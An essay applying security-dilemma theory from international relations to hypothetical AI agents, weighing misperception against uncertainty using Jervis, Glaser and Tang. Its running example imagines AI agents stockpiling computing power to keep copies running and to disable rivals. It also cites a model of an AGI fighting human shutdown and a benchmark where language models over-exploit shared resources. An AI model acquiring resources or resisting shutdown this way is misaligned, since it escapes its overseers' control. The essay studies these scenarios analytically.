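# Whether perfectly rational AI agents would escape the security dilemma

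## The security dilemma and what idealized rationality means

A security dilemma arises when one agent's efforts to protect itself make another, equally peaceful agent less safe. The idea comes from the study of international politics, where the agents are states and their efforts mostly involve armies, fleets and border territory. Writers on artificial intelligence have recently applied it to AI systems, which may come to hold resources and watch one another with no one able to settle their disputes.

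Suppose two AI agents have limited aims: one manages freight for a shipping company, and the other runs experiments for a laboratory. Each has all the computing power its work needs, and neither would gain anything by shutting the other down. But both need to stay in operation, and spare computing power would help them detect intrusions, keep copies of themselves running and disable an attacker. The freight agent therefore sets some aside. The laboratory agent sees this reserve growing, cannot tell whether it is for defence or attack, and starts building its own. The freight agent sees that and adds to its reserve. After several rounds, both hold large reserves and are in more danger than when they began. Could this happen if both agents reasoned perfectly?

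*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a paper on the security of interacting AI agents, raises the possibility in a footnote that sufficiently robust AI could resolve conflicts better than humans, partly by calibrating uncertainty to avoid needless escalation. The main text, though, warns that AI in military command could speed up escalation. But calibrating uncertainty means holding as much doubt as the evidence warrants, not eliminating doubt, and much of the dispute concerns that difference.

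A race similar to the one between the two agents already occurs among language models. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes GovSim, a benchmark in which 15 models managed a shared lake, a common pasture and industrial pollution. The paper notes that when one agent over-exploits a resource, others often extract more themselves. The resemblance is only partial, because an agent that takes fish before the others do may simply want fish, whereas the agents in a security dilemma would stop if they felt safe.

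### Anarchy and the stag hunt

The term "security dilemma" dates from the first years of the nuclear age. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, described groups that live side by side with no higher unity over them. Political scientists call this condition anarchy, meaning that no authority above the agents can enforce agreements or protect them, not that there is disorder. Groups in anarchy gather power to escape the power of others, the others feel less secure and prepare for the worst, and a "vicious circle" begins. The historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar idea at the same time. He wrote in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950) that long after a war, historians often find two half-right parties caught in a "terrible predicament" where each had seen only the other's crimes.

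Butterfield and Herz disagreed about whether the dilemma could be escaped. According to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), a study of Herz's thought, Butterfield saw no prospect that leaders would overcome what he called Hobbesian fear, the mutual fear of parties with no one to protect them from each other. Herz thought that adversaries could come to recognise each other's hostile acts as defensive responses to their own. Butterfield's view is hard to apply to perfect reasoners, however, because he assumed an ordinary amount of greed and wilfulness in people. *Butterfield and the Tragedy of Politics* (2026), an essay on his place among the realists, traces his view of the predicament to a belief in universal human sin.

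The political scientist Robert Jervis gave a cleaner version in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), using Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they trap the stag and eat well. If one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter most prefers a share of the stag, then chasing a rabbit while the others wait, then everyone chasing rabbits, and finally waiting at his post while someone else runs off. A hunter will therefore stay if he expects the others to stay, and desert otherwise. Jervis gave several reasons he might doubt them: another hunter might not understand the situation, might lose control of himself at the sight of a rabbit, or might suspect that a third member of the party is unreliable. Voicing these doubts makes things worse, because the others then have more reason to expect the doubter to leave, which gives him more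 reason to go.

Only some of these doubts concern stupidity or weak will. Perfectly sensible people could still have the suspicion about a third hunter. When the stakes are high, even a little suspicion can be enough to make a hunter abandon the stag. A man who will starve unless he eats today may go for the rabbit even though he prefers venison and trusts his friends. According to Jervis, the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else.

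States, he argued, face difficulties that the hunters do not. A state that is satisfied now may not be later, since leaders cannot bind their successors or even themselves. States also seek control over resources and land beyond their borders to secure wartime supplies, sometimes even when they would prefer the status quo. And many of the means by which a state protects itself endanger others. This third difficulty is the security dilemma proper, although the political scientist Shiping Tang has since argued for a stricter definition. Bars on a house's windows alarm only burglars, but between the world wars, a British navy large enough to keep the country's shipping lanes open threatened every other state with a coast, overseas trade or colonies. Computing power that can be used either to repel an attack or to launch one is more like the navy than the window bars.

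### Assurance games and hidden goals

Game theorists call a situation like the stag hunt an assurance game. Each agent does best to show restraint if the other does, and to arm if the other arms. The game has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual arming, in which neither agent would gain by changing its choice alone. Both agents prefer mutual restraint, but an agent that expects the other to arm does best to arm too, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

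An actor can also miss the better outcome by failing to think of it. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the Persian-Afghan border. It compared what would follow if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone did, and if both did, but left out the case in which neither built. It concluded in favour of building. A perfect reasoner would not make that mistake, but might still build if it thought Russia likely enough to do the same.

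*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) applies this kind of game to human authorities and an artificial general intelligence (AGI), both assumed to be rational. The humans can trust the AGI or move to shut it down, and the AGI can cooperate or fight. The game again has a peaceful equilibrium and a dangerous one, but the peaceful one requires that the AGI do better by cooperating with trusting humans than by fighting them. If it does better by fighting, the humans have good reason to expect betrayal and to strike first. The game is then neither an assurance game nor a security dilemma as defined above, because one of the players really is a threat.

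A security seeker prefers mutual restraint to exploiting a restrained partner, while a greedy agent would expand at others' expense even if it were already secure. Glaser (1997) chose the word "greedy" in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* because he found that "expansionist" and "aggressive" could also describe a state that expands out of fear. A security seeker still arms when it expects the other to arm, so its conduct can look just like a greedy agent's.

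An agent's type is what it privately knows about its own goals. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) describes the usual model of the security dilemma, in which one or both states are uncertain of the other's type. The other state may be a security seeker, with the preferences of the stag hunt, or greedy, with the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player would rather exploit a cooperating partner than cooperate with it. Conflict between two security seekers then comes from mistaken distrust, and the open question is how that distrust can be mistaken but still rational.

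### Blunders and tragedies

A spiral is a self-reinforcing sequence in which each side's defensive measures raise the other's suspicion and prompt countermeasures. Spirals can have different causes. In *Three Types of Spirals*, a short note for an MIT course on the causes of war, Van Evera complained that Jervis's earlier book on misperception had never spelled out the elements of spirals, and he supplied a classification.

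In his account, some spirals result from mistakes. A government may believe that threats make others compliant. When its threats produce hostility instead, it concludes that they were too mild and issues stronger ones. Kaiser Wilhelm II is one of his examples. A government may also misjudge what matters to the other side. In 1950 the United States did not realise that China saw a vital interest in keeping American forces away from the Yalu river, and it unwittingly harmed that interest as its troops approached the river. In 1978 Jervis had described a similar failure of empathy, in which a state assumes that its peaceful purpose is obvious to everyone and so takes any objection to its arms as proof of aggression. His example was Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who in 1949 responded to the idea that the NATO treaty might alarm an innocent country by citing the proverb that the guilty flee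 when no one pursues. States can also make the opposite error. Jervis observed that Britain in the 1930s was so alert to the danger of needless conflict that it treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

Other spirals are tragedies, in which a state knows that its measures threaten its neighbours and expects a hostile response, but sees no other way to be safe. Van Evera holds that these conflicts arise from bad circumstances, without any misperception. He would reserve "spiral model" for conflicts that misperception feeds and call the tragic ones "security dilemma" conflicts, though he concedes that they too are spirals in the strict sense. Glaser instead treats the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model. Their disagreement is partly about labels, though readers could easily mistake it for one about facts. The wider usage, which counts both kinds of conflict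 as spirals, has the advantage of not settling by definition whether perfect reasoners can fall into one.

Van Evera's cures for the blunders are to study the other side's interests and learn how states really respond to threats. Perfect reasoners would do both unprompted, so they would avoid the blunders. The tragic kind is harder to assess. If each side knew for certain that the other sought only security, would always do so, and expected restraint in return, it is hard to see why arming would be the only way to be safe. The tragic spiral therefore seems to require some doubt about the other side's present goals, its future goals, or what it expects.

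### How a perfect reasoner handles doubt

The standard account of how to reason under uncertainty is Bayesian. An agent gives every claim a probability, called the prior before it sees a new piece of evidence and the posterior after it takes that evidence into account. Bayes's rule determines how the agent should update the prior, based on how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

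Suppose that the freight agent begins by giving a probability of one in ten to the claim that the laboratory agent is greedy. It then observes the laboratory agent buying a large block of computing power. Suppose further that eight in ten greedy agents would make such a purchase, and four in ten security seekers, who would do it for protection. Out of a hundred agents like this one, ten are greedy and eight of those buy; ninety are security seekers and thirty-six of those buy. Of the forty-four buyers, then, eight are greedy, and the posterior is about 18 percent. The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

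posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if greedy ÷ probability of the evidence if a security seeker)

In the example, the prior odds that the agent is greedy are 1 to 9. A greedy agent is twice as likely as a non-greedy one to make the purchase, so the posterior odds are 2 to 9.

The laboratory agent in the story is peaceful, yet the freight agent's suspicion of it has nearly doubled without any mistake in reasoning. A false or exaggerated suspicion is therefore not necessarily a misperception, which is a belief about another agent that departs systematically from what the evidence warrants. Ambiguous evidence can mislead even an agent that reasons correctly, and better reasoning would not remove that error.

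Some kinds of suspicion also violate Bayes's rule. If both types were equally likely to make the purchase, the two probabilities would cancel and the posterior would equal the prior. Glaser makes this criticism of Jervis, who had observed that states often cannot infer motives from weapons and therefore tend to assume the worst. States may behave this way, but the inference is flawed because their estimates should not change without additional information. Anyone who claims that perfect reasoners can spiral must therefore explain why arming should count as evidence of greed.

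### Three meanings of "perfectly rational"

In the narrowest sense, idealized rationality means that an agent updates correctly on evidence and chooses the best action given its beliefs. This definition does not restrict the agent's priors, so two perfectly rational agents may start with different ones, and neither has to believe that the other reasons well.

Game theorists usually assume more. They add a common prior, the assumption that agents with the same information would hold the same beliefs. They often add common knowledge of rationality as well, meaning that each agent is rational, each knows that the other is, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. With these assumptions, the hunter no longer has to worry that his companion might misunderstand the situation or act on impulse, but he still doesn't know whether his companion likes rabbit better than stag. *Game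 Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) describes how such beliefs work in games that model computer security. The players' types generally come from a common prior, and the players hold Bayesian beliefs about one another's types, which they update as they observe one another's actions. They start with the same estimate of how common each type is, but each player still has private knowledge of its own goals.

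A third meaning gives the agents all of this and also access to each other's goals. This is a natural picture of very advanced AI, and it makes the dilemma look much easier to escape, but it does so by adding information. Showing a flawless poker player the other hand would make the game simpler without making the player any better at reasoning. Even with access to each other's present goals, the agents would still face Jervis's worry that goals may change.

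Much of the dispute depends on which of these meanings a writer has in mind. Writers who expect perfect reasoners to recognise each other as peaceful, and therefore trust each other, assume that the agents can see each other's goals, while those who expect the agents to be trapped usually assume that goals are hidden. Both can be right about the agents they describe. Whether real AI agents could inspect one another's goals depends on technology, not on how rationality is defined.

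The view that spirals rest on misperception draws above all on Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, with its list of biases, and it implies that better reasoners should largely escape them. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* describes offensive realists as holding that states cannot know one another's motives, which would leave careful reasoners in doubt as well. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues from the structure of international politics that great powers are always under the dilemma and almost invariably compete. Defensive realists reply that a state can reveal its preferences by changing its military posture. This is an example of a costly signal, an act that reveals an agent's type because the other type would lose too much by copying it. Yoder thinks such signals are harder to send than much of the literature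 suggests.

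## The view that spirals rest on misperception

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis used experimental psychology and diplomatic history to explain why leaders misjudge other states and in which direction they tend to err. Four of the errors he described matter most for spirals because each makes the next more likely.

### How the errors feed one another

A state's leaders know why they bought their weapons, but they rarely notice how those weapons look to other states. In his 1978 article, Jervis gave the example of Sir Edward Grey, the British Foreign Secretary, who told King Edward VII before the First World War that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Grey had a point about the German fleet, but the British often overlooked that their own navy could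 take Germany's colonies and stop its trade in any quarrel, as the Germans knew well. Van Evera adds that governments often believe a whitewashed history of their own conduct, so they don't know what grievances they have caused or why anyone should fear them.

A state that thinks its peacefulness is obvious will take the other side's response as proof of hostility, as in Acheson's proverb about the guilty. The inference would be sound if the other side knew the state was harmless, but it does not.

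The freight agent's example shows how much this misperception can matter. When the agent expected eight in ten greedy agents and four in ten security seekers to buy, a purchase raised its suspicion of greed from 10 percent to about 18 percent. Suppose instead that it considers itself so plainly harmless that it expects only one in ten security seekers to want protection. It then believes a greedy agent is eight times as likely to buy as a security seeker, so a purchase raises the odds of greed from 1:9 to 8:9, or 47 percent. The agent applied Bayes's rule correctly in both cases, and its only error was misjudging how it looked to others in the second.

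In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) found a similar misreading in the nuclear arms competition. Each superpower tended to believe that the other wanted nuclear superiority for political leverage. Evidence from after the mid-1960s suggests that neither did, and that both mainly feared falling behind.

Once leaders believe that a rival is hostile, they interpret new evidence to fit that belief, taking threats as confirmation and concessions as tricks. According to the historian Vladimir Pechatnov, whom Jervis cites, Stalin's 1945 letters to his foreign minister, Molotov, show that he saw the British and Americans as rivals at best and hidden enemies at worst. If Stalin allowed only those two possibilities, he had no way to recognise a friendly act.

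Jervis thought some of this stubbornness was rational. Scientists also keep a well-supported theory after a few awkward observations, and they would learn little if they dropped it each time. Under Bayes's rule, a strong prior can likewise survive some contrary evidence. The mistake is to interpret evidence in light of a belief and then count that evidence as fresh support for the belief. Suppose the laboratory agent does four things that a greedy agent and a security seeker would be equally likely to do. The freight agent's suspicion that the laboratory agent is greedy should stay at 10 percent. If the freight agent instead treats each act as twice as likely from a greedy agent as from a security seeker, its suspicion rises to 64 percent.

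Observers also tend to see a rival as more unified and deliberate than it is, and to mistake an accident, a muddle or a subordinate acting on his own for a plan. During the Cold War, American officials often thought Moscow was behind conflicts in the Third World, but in Jervis's account Soviet leaders were mostly exploiting openings that local actors had made. Similarly, Western leaders assumed the worst because Soviet forces in Europe were large and ready to take the offensive. Jervis sees no reason to think that Soviet leaders seriously considered an unprovoked all-out attack after 1950. The offensive posture lasted because few civilian leaders knew much about it, and because Brezhnev and his immediate successors avoided challenging the military. The United States responded with larger and more varied nuclear forces, which threatened the Soviet Union in turn.

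An observer who treats every stray act by another state as part of a plan sees more signs of hostility that seem to confirm his beliefs. His own state arms further while he remains sure that its weapons alarm nobody, and the cycle repeats.

### Experiments on security dilemma thinking

In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) looked for these habits of mind in a survey experiment on how members of the public in China and the United States thought about each other's country. They found evidence of security dilemma thinking in both publics, especially pronounced among the Chinese respondents.

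They also tested a popular remedy, perspective-taking, or trying to see a situation as the other side sees it. It changed which policies people preferred, but often towards escalation, and the effect depended on what people already believed. This is a problem for the view that spirals persist because people fail to see how they look to others. An American who imagines the view from Beijing may conclude that China is frightened and would welcome reassurance, or that it is frightened and preparing to fight.

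Other studies have found mixed results. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, reanalyses survey and experimental data from both countries. It reports that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation, although little of the effect came through beliefs about the security dilemma. In *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes*, a survey experiment with 6,292 respondents, cues to consider another country's view modestly raised support for international cooperation, but only among people with weak party loyalties. Abbe (2026), in a monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, warns that perspective-taking carries risks. Empathy does not seem to be a dependable cure, at least in the form a survey can deliver.

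Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tried other remedies in parallel experiments in the two countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to think about the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, about economic ties, about nuclear weapons, or about how the dilemma works in both directions. None of the prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. The reminder that the dilemma works both ways is the most relevant here, because it directly supplies what Jervis's leaders overlook. It may have failed because a brief prompt is too weak to undo a bias, or because people had other reasons for distrust that the prompt did not address.

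Studies of how people think give the misperception view better support. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer combined an experiment under time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, an analysis of texts from American foreign policy elites during the Cold War, and a case study of Ronald Reagan. They found that people favour retaliation and standing firm when they rely on intuition, and tend towards diplomacy when they think carefully. *The Damocles Delusion* reports that a sense of power makes people see more threats. In American diplomatic records from the Cold War, language expressing a sense of American power accompanied greater perceived threat from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong, and words associated with intuitive thinking accounted for the link. If gut feeling exaggerates threats, an agent that always reasons carefully should perceive fewer threats.

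Kertzer and colleagues ran three large experiments on biases that favour hawkish choices, such as dismissing an offer because an adversary made it, and found that groups were as prone to them as individuals. In a later experiment, groups gave higher first estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised them less when given new information.

Many of these studies tested ordinary citizens, who do not decide whether to build fleets. That may matter less than it seems, since Kertzer reviewed 162 paired treatments given to both elites and the public and found that political scientists exaggerate how much the two groups differ. The larger limitation is that every respondent was human. The experiments can show that a bias is present or that a prompt changes it, but not whether people with no biases would avoid a spiral.

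### Jervis on the Cold War

The Cold War looks like the obvious example of two frightened powers misreading each other. When Jervis examined in 2001 whether it was a security dilemma, he first set out what the archives should show if it was. One or both sides should have been deeply afraid of aggression, and each should have thought its own conduct defensive. Fear of being exploited should have been the main obstacle to a settlement. The two sides should also have been able to avoid much of the conflict if each could have read the other's motives.

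He concluded that the Cold War had elements of a security dilemma but that its root was "at best" a clash of social systems. Soviet leaders did not want to preserve the status quo. They believed that history was moving towards communism and that they had a duty to help it along, though they would not risk what they already held. When Khrushchev met Kennedy in Vienna in 1961, Kennedy asked that the struggle of ideas not affect either country's vital security interests. Khrushchev answered that conflict was inevitable if this meant confining communism to the countries that already had it. Understanding each other's motives better would not have removed that disagreement.

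Stalin had been harder still to reassure, partly because he needed foreign enemies to justify repression at home. Even if security was his main goal, Jervis doubts that Stalin would have felt safe without a complete American withdrawal from Western Europe and a largely compliant continent.

The United States, by contrast, had most of what it valued and would gladly have frozen the status quo. But American officials did not think the status quo would last, and they thought a Soviet gain in one country would lead to others. So they tried to reduce Soviet influence, which in practice was hard to distinguish from expansion. Jervis calls this a "deep" security dilemma. Both sides may be willing to give up expansion in exchange for safety, but shifts in power, new technology, events that neither controls or the amount of safety each demands can prevent such a bargain. If each side feels safe only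 with a larger army than the other, no arrangement can satisfy both, even if they understand each other perfectly.

Fear did not always lead to a spiral. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, fear of nuclear war kept both sides from pressing for all they could get. Whatever fear Stalin had of an American attack produced more restraint than belligerence.

Misperception still did harm. By the early 1950s there were outlines of a European settlement that both sides could tolerate, but they took almost 25 years to formalise it. Jervis thinks they could have stabilised it sooner, and with less strife, if each had understood the other's fears. He also thinks more empathy would have helped with the arms competition. On his account, better perception would have made the Cold War less expensive and less dangerous but would not have ended it.

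Jervis's verdict that the Cold War was not a security dilemma surprised some of his readers. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, the historian Francis Gavin recalls asking him what would count as one if the Cold War did not. Jervis admitted in *Psychology and Security* that he had given different answers over the years, so his verdict does not settle the matter, but it does take away the misperception view's most famous example.

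### Anarchy first, bias second

Jervis wrote that the security dilemma arises from anarchy and not from misperception. In a line from his 1976 book that the NonZero Newsletter quotes, he said that states seeking to defend themselves get "too much and too little". They get too much because the arms also allow them to attack, and too little because the neighbours they now threaten arm in response. This description involves no misperception, yet people often summarise Jervis as saying that the dilemma is a mistake, in which states misperceive each other's defensive acts as aggressive. A *Journal of Politics* blog post about the partisanship experiment defines it in roughly this way.

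In 2001 Jervis also noted that if the Cold War was a security dilemma, its decision makers may have been wrong without being unreasonable. Their evidence was ambiguous, and trusting a hostile power would have been dangerous.

The political scientist James Fearon reads Jervis as adding a psychological bias to a structural problem. Anarchy gives two peaceful states some reason to fear each other, and the bias makes them more afraid than they have reason to be. Tang similarly treats misperception as only a regulator, a factor that makes a security dilemma milder or more severe but doesn't create it. On either account, a problem would remain without the bias, and the question is how large it would be.

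### Would unbiased agents escape?

If the freight agent and the laboratory agent made none of the errors Jervis described, the freight agent would know that a reserve large enough to disable an attacker could also disable the laboratory agent. It would expect the laboratory agent to respond, and would count that response as a disadvantage of buying the reserve. It would then decide against some purchases that would otherwise have seemed sensible.

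If the laboratory agent built a reserve in response, the freight agent would know that either a greedy agent or a frightened security seeker might do this. If both types were equally likely to respond this way, the freight agent would grow no more suspicious.

An unbiased agent would also give restraint its proper weight. With the original figures, seeing no purchase lowers its suspicion from 10 percent to less than 4, whereas an agent already convinced of the other's hostility might dismiss the restraint as a ruse. As long as the two types keep behaving differently, an unbiased agent will tend to learn which one it faces. It would not mistake a scheduling fault or an unauthorised order by someone at the laboratory for a strategy.

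Each of these corrections makes a spiral less likely to sustain itself. Let *k* be the size of each agent's response as a multiple of the increase that provoked it. If *k* is 0.5, a first purchase of 10 units leads to responses of 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and total purchases never exceed 20. If *k* is 1.2, the responses grow to 12, 14.4, 17.3 and so on. The errors Jervis describes all raise *k*. If unbiased agents would have a *k* of 0.5 and bias raises it to 1.2, removing the bias ends the spiral.

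This is a good argument for expecting unbiased agents to have fewer and slower spirals, but they would avoid them altogether only if spirals require bias. If *k* would be 1.05 without any bias, correcting the errors would slow the race but not stop it. We cannot tell from the history that Jervis collected whether spirals require bias, because fallible people have run every state in it.

Some danger could remain even if the agents corrected these errors. An agent that understands how threatening it looks also knows that the other agent has a motive to strike it. Whether it can safely wait depends on how vulnerable it is. Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, protected by the sea, could wait for an aggressor to reveal itself before acting. Austria had strong powers all around it and would already have been in grave danger by then, so it had to threaten or harm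 others to protect itself. A clearer view of its neighbours' motives might have helped, but Austria would still have lacked the protection that the sea gave Britain.

Even if the freight agent reads the other's reply correctly, it may learn nothing from it. If a security seeker and a greedy agent would reply in the same way, the freight agent's estimate that the other is greedy stays at 10 percent. That may be enough to justify another purchase if an attack would destroy the freight agent. The freight agent can learn the truth over time only if security seekers behave differently from greedy agents, and frightened security seekers may not.

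Seeing accurately that the other agent is divided or accident-prone can still be worrying. If the freight agent realises that a fault in the laboratory's scheduler caused an alarming purchase, it has less reason to suspect hostile intent, but it also knows that the laboratory's peaceful goals do not fully control what the laboratory agent does. Similarly, if Western leaders had known how little Soviet civilians oversaw their army's offensive plans, they might have blamed the civilians less but still wanted protection from the army.

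Defenders of the misperception view can reply that such fears would usually be small, and that careful reasoners' responses to each other would fade. That may be true in many cases, but it depends on the stakes and the information available, and a lack of bias does not guarantee it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, analyse three sources of conflict: uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, imperfect observation of its actions, and uncertainty about what it believes. They call imperfect observation "misperception", but it can occur without bias, for example when an agent has unclear information about a rival's purchases.

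## The view that uncertainty is enough

On the rival view, two peaceful agents can come to fear each other simply because neither knows what the other wants or will do, however well they reason.

### From anarchy to war

Tang set out this account explicitly in *The Security Dilemma* (2009), an article in *Security Studies*. He argued that under anarchy, no state can be certain of another's present or future intentions. This uncertainty makes states afraid, and fear leads them to accumulate power, some of which they could use to attack. This buildup activates a dormant dilemma, which can then lead through a spiral to war.

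Tang counts three conditions as essential to the security dilemma: anarchy, a lack of malign intentions on both sides, and some accumulation of power. A state whose neighbour means to attack faces an ordinary threat rather than a security dilemma, and the dilemma stays dormant if neither state has armed. Tang holds that psychology only affects how severe the dilemma is, so it can persist without any bias.

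The first step in the argument is weaker than it looks, because anarchy makes uncertainty about intentions dangerous but does not by itself create it. People who live under a police force cannot read their neighbours' minds, but they feel safe because someone would stop a burglar. Two agents with no authority above them, on the other hand, might know each other's plans in detail.

The last step, from hostility to war, is incomplete too. In a note to *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser observes that even after insecurity has made two states hostile, it is still puzzling that they don't compromise, since fighting harms both. Fearon had raised this puzzle two years earlier. A spiral may make war more likely, but it doesn't explain why two careful reasoners would fail to find a bargain that both prefer to fighting.

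Tang qualifies the middle of the chain. He allows in a footnote that structure alone may not drive states into conflict, and he calls human psychology "indispensable". This seems to conflict with his treatment of psychology as only a regulator, but the two claims are consistent if he is distinguishing biases from fear itself. A bias changes how much fear a given amount of uncertainty produces, whereas on his account a creature that could not feel fear would have no reason to accumulate power.

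Fear matters to the chain only because it gives a state a reason to spend resources on protection, and a calculation can give an AI agent the same reason, even though the agent may have nothing like human fear. Suppose the freight agent thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the laboratory agent will attack. It would lose 100 units in an attack, and a reserve that costs 3 units would halve the damage. The reserve cuts the expected loss from 10 units to 5, which is more than its price, so the agent buys it. If the chance of attack were only 2 percent, the reserve would save just 1 unit and the agent would not buy it, though a frightened person might. Tang's footnote therefore matters most for an agent that gives no weight to its own survival, because the chain breaks only in that case.

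### How arming can leave the builder less safe

Glaser's 1997 article is the main statement of the view that rational actors face the security dilemma. Alexander Wendt, who argued that states' shared ideas shape what anarchy is like, had explained competition partly by assuming that a few states are predators. Glaser replied that a weaker assumption is enough. States that are uncertain about each other's motives, and whose defences threaten one another, will compete even if none of them is a predator.

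He also found a gap in Jervis's explanation of why arming is self-defeating. Jervis said that a state ends up with too little security because its neighbours arm in response. But if the freight agent buys 10 units of computing power and the laboratory agent then buys 10, the freight agent is worse off than just after its purchase, but may be no worse off than before either agent bought anything. The neighbour's response alone therefore doesn't explain why the whole exchange leaves the freight agent less safe.

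One answer is wasted resources. Glaser credits this emphasis to Glenn Snyder, who applied it to alliances. In Snyder's account, every state would be better off outside them, but each joins one for fear of the others, and the resulting blocs are expensive and make nobody safer. A second answer is that two large military forces can be more dangerous than two small ones if each is big enough to disable the other in a surprise attack.

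A build-up can also make the other side harder to deter, because a state that feels less secure has more to gain from extra territory, allies or resources. In Glaser's example, one state moves into part of a buffer zone and its adversary responds by taking the rest. Jervis treated the search for security beyond one's borders as a separate problem, but Glaser counts it as part of the security dilemma.

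Finally, a build-up may lead the other side to conclude that the builder is greedy. Glaser adds in a note that it may also alarm the other side by leading it to conclude, correctly, that the builder cares a great deal about security or demands a lot of it, because such a state is also hard to deter.

Glaser argues that arming is evidence of greed, even though frightened security seekers also arm, as long as the observer thinks the builder might already have felt secure. A security seeker that felt secure would have no reason to arm, while a greedy agent would arm anyway. Suppose the laboratory agent thinks that three in four security seekers in the freight agent's position would be frightened enough to arm, and that every greedy agent would arm. If it initially sees a 10 percent chance that the freight agent is greedy, a purchase of arms raises that to about 13 percent. Andrew Kydd built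 this mechanism into a formal model the same year.

Rational agents would foresee all these drawbacks and weigh them before arming, and sometimes they would hold back. *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, a later article by Glaser, distinguishes rational from suboptimal arming by whether a build-up is the state's best way to achieve security and protect its other vital interests. If a state's circumstances require a build-up, arming can be the right choice despite the risk of provoking a war. Perfect reasoners would avoid suboptimal build-ups, much as they would avoid the blunders Van Evera describes, but they would still carry out the rational ones.

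### The adversary's greed and what it knows

Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on two features of military technology. One is the offence-defence balance, or how much easier it is to attack than to defend. The other is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Glaser added how greedy the adversary is and how much it knows about the state's own motives.

Including greedy states stretches the concept, since a security dilemma in Tang's sense requires both sides to be peaceful. Randall Schweller made a similar objection. Glaser includes them because a greedy state can also be insecure. Restraint makes it militarily easier for such a state to expand but also gives it less reason to, and the second effect may outweigh the first. If a greedy state already feels safe, unilateral concessions only make expansion easier.

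This is why it matters whether a rival is greedy or insecure. According to Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, the standard advice for dealing with a greedy state is to deter it. For the United States facing China and Russia, that would mean building up its military advantages, communicating resolve and working to weaken both rivals economically and politically. If China and Russia are insecure, the same measures may make them more dangerous. A perfectly rational government would still have to decide whether to follow this advice with imperfect evidence about which kind of rival it faced.

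The second addition matters for perfect reasoners because it makes the dilemma shrink as agents learn more about one another. If the laboratory agent is almost certain that the freight agent wants only to move freight, it has little reason to worry about the freight agent's reserve. It does not need to respond, so the freight agent sees no reason to buy more. If the laboratory agent knows little, the same reserve is much more alarming. Glaser's version of the view therefore predicts that agents with good information about one another would have a mild dilemma or none, which means the dilemma is not a permanent feature of anarchy.

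Such information can come from politics as well as from weapons. Glaser reports the suggestion that mature democracies are easier to understand because their open domestic debates would be hard to stage just to fool a foreign rival. But a democracy that overestimates how well others understand it can make Acheson's error, so its openness helps only if the rival actually learns from it.

Even full knowledge of each other's motives might not be enough to reassure states. Tang objects that Glaser writes about motives where he should write about intentions. A state that wants only security may still plan to attack because it has concluded that conquest is the surest way to be safe. A neighbour that knew its motives were purely defensive would still have reason to fear it.

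Glaser concedes much of this in his notes. He writes that a state motivated entirely by security might still choose war. Eliminating the dilemma would therefore require the adversary to know both that the state seeks only security and that it does not fear the adversary. He adds that a security seeker facing a greedy adversary would come to see value in expansion, so its preferences would look like those of the prisoner's dilemma instead of the stag hunt. Some of his game-theorist colleagues objected that an agent's payoffs should not depend on whom it is facing, and he accepted that a better treatment would need a game played over several periods.

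The objection matters for AI agents because knowing an agent's goals is not enough to know its plans. Even if the laboratory agent could read the freight agent's goals and saw that it cared only about freight, it would still need to know what the freight agent believed about the laboratory. A freight agent that feared an attack might strike first to protect its freight.

### Assuming the worst

Booth and Wheeler (2008) argue in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* that governments can never be completely sure of the present and future motives of those able to harm them, a condition they call "unresolvable uncertainty". They give two main reasons. The first is that weapons are ambiguous. A shield looks defensive, but it also lets a soldier attack more safely with his sword. Critics of American missile defence made this argument about a system that the US government presented as protection against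 Iran and North Korea. Combined with American nuclear missiles, they argued, the system might help the United States survive retaliation if it struck first. The second reason is the problem of other minds. No government can fully understand another's hopes and fears, and governments make this harder by keeping secrets and deceiving each other.

Booth and Wheeler divide the security dilemma into two steps. Leaders first face a dilemma of interpretation, deciding whether another state's military preparations are defensive or offensive, and then a dilemma of response, choosing between deterrence and reassurance. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would not need to settle the first question to answer the second. It could assign a probability to each interpretation and choose the response with the best expected outcome, which might be a modest precaution that would blunt an attack without alarming a peaceful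 neighbour. It would still be uncertain, but it would avoid some of the harm that comes from treating a doubtful case as clearly defensive or clearly offensive.

Offensive realists draw a much harsher conclusion from the same uncertainty. Booth and Wheeler quote Barry Posen's advice that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible". Under this rule no evidence could reassure anyone, because evidence can show that hostility is unlikely but cannot rule it out. No country with a space programme, for example, could prove that it could not possibly turn its civilian space technology to military use. Booth and Wheeler cite Bruce Blair and Chen Yali's observation that China could do nothing to convince American worst-case analysts on this point.

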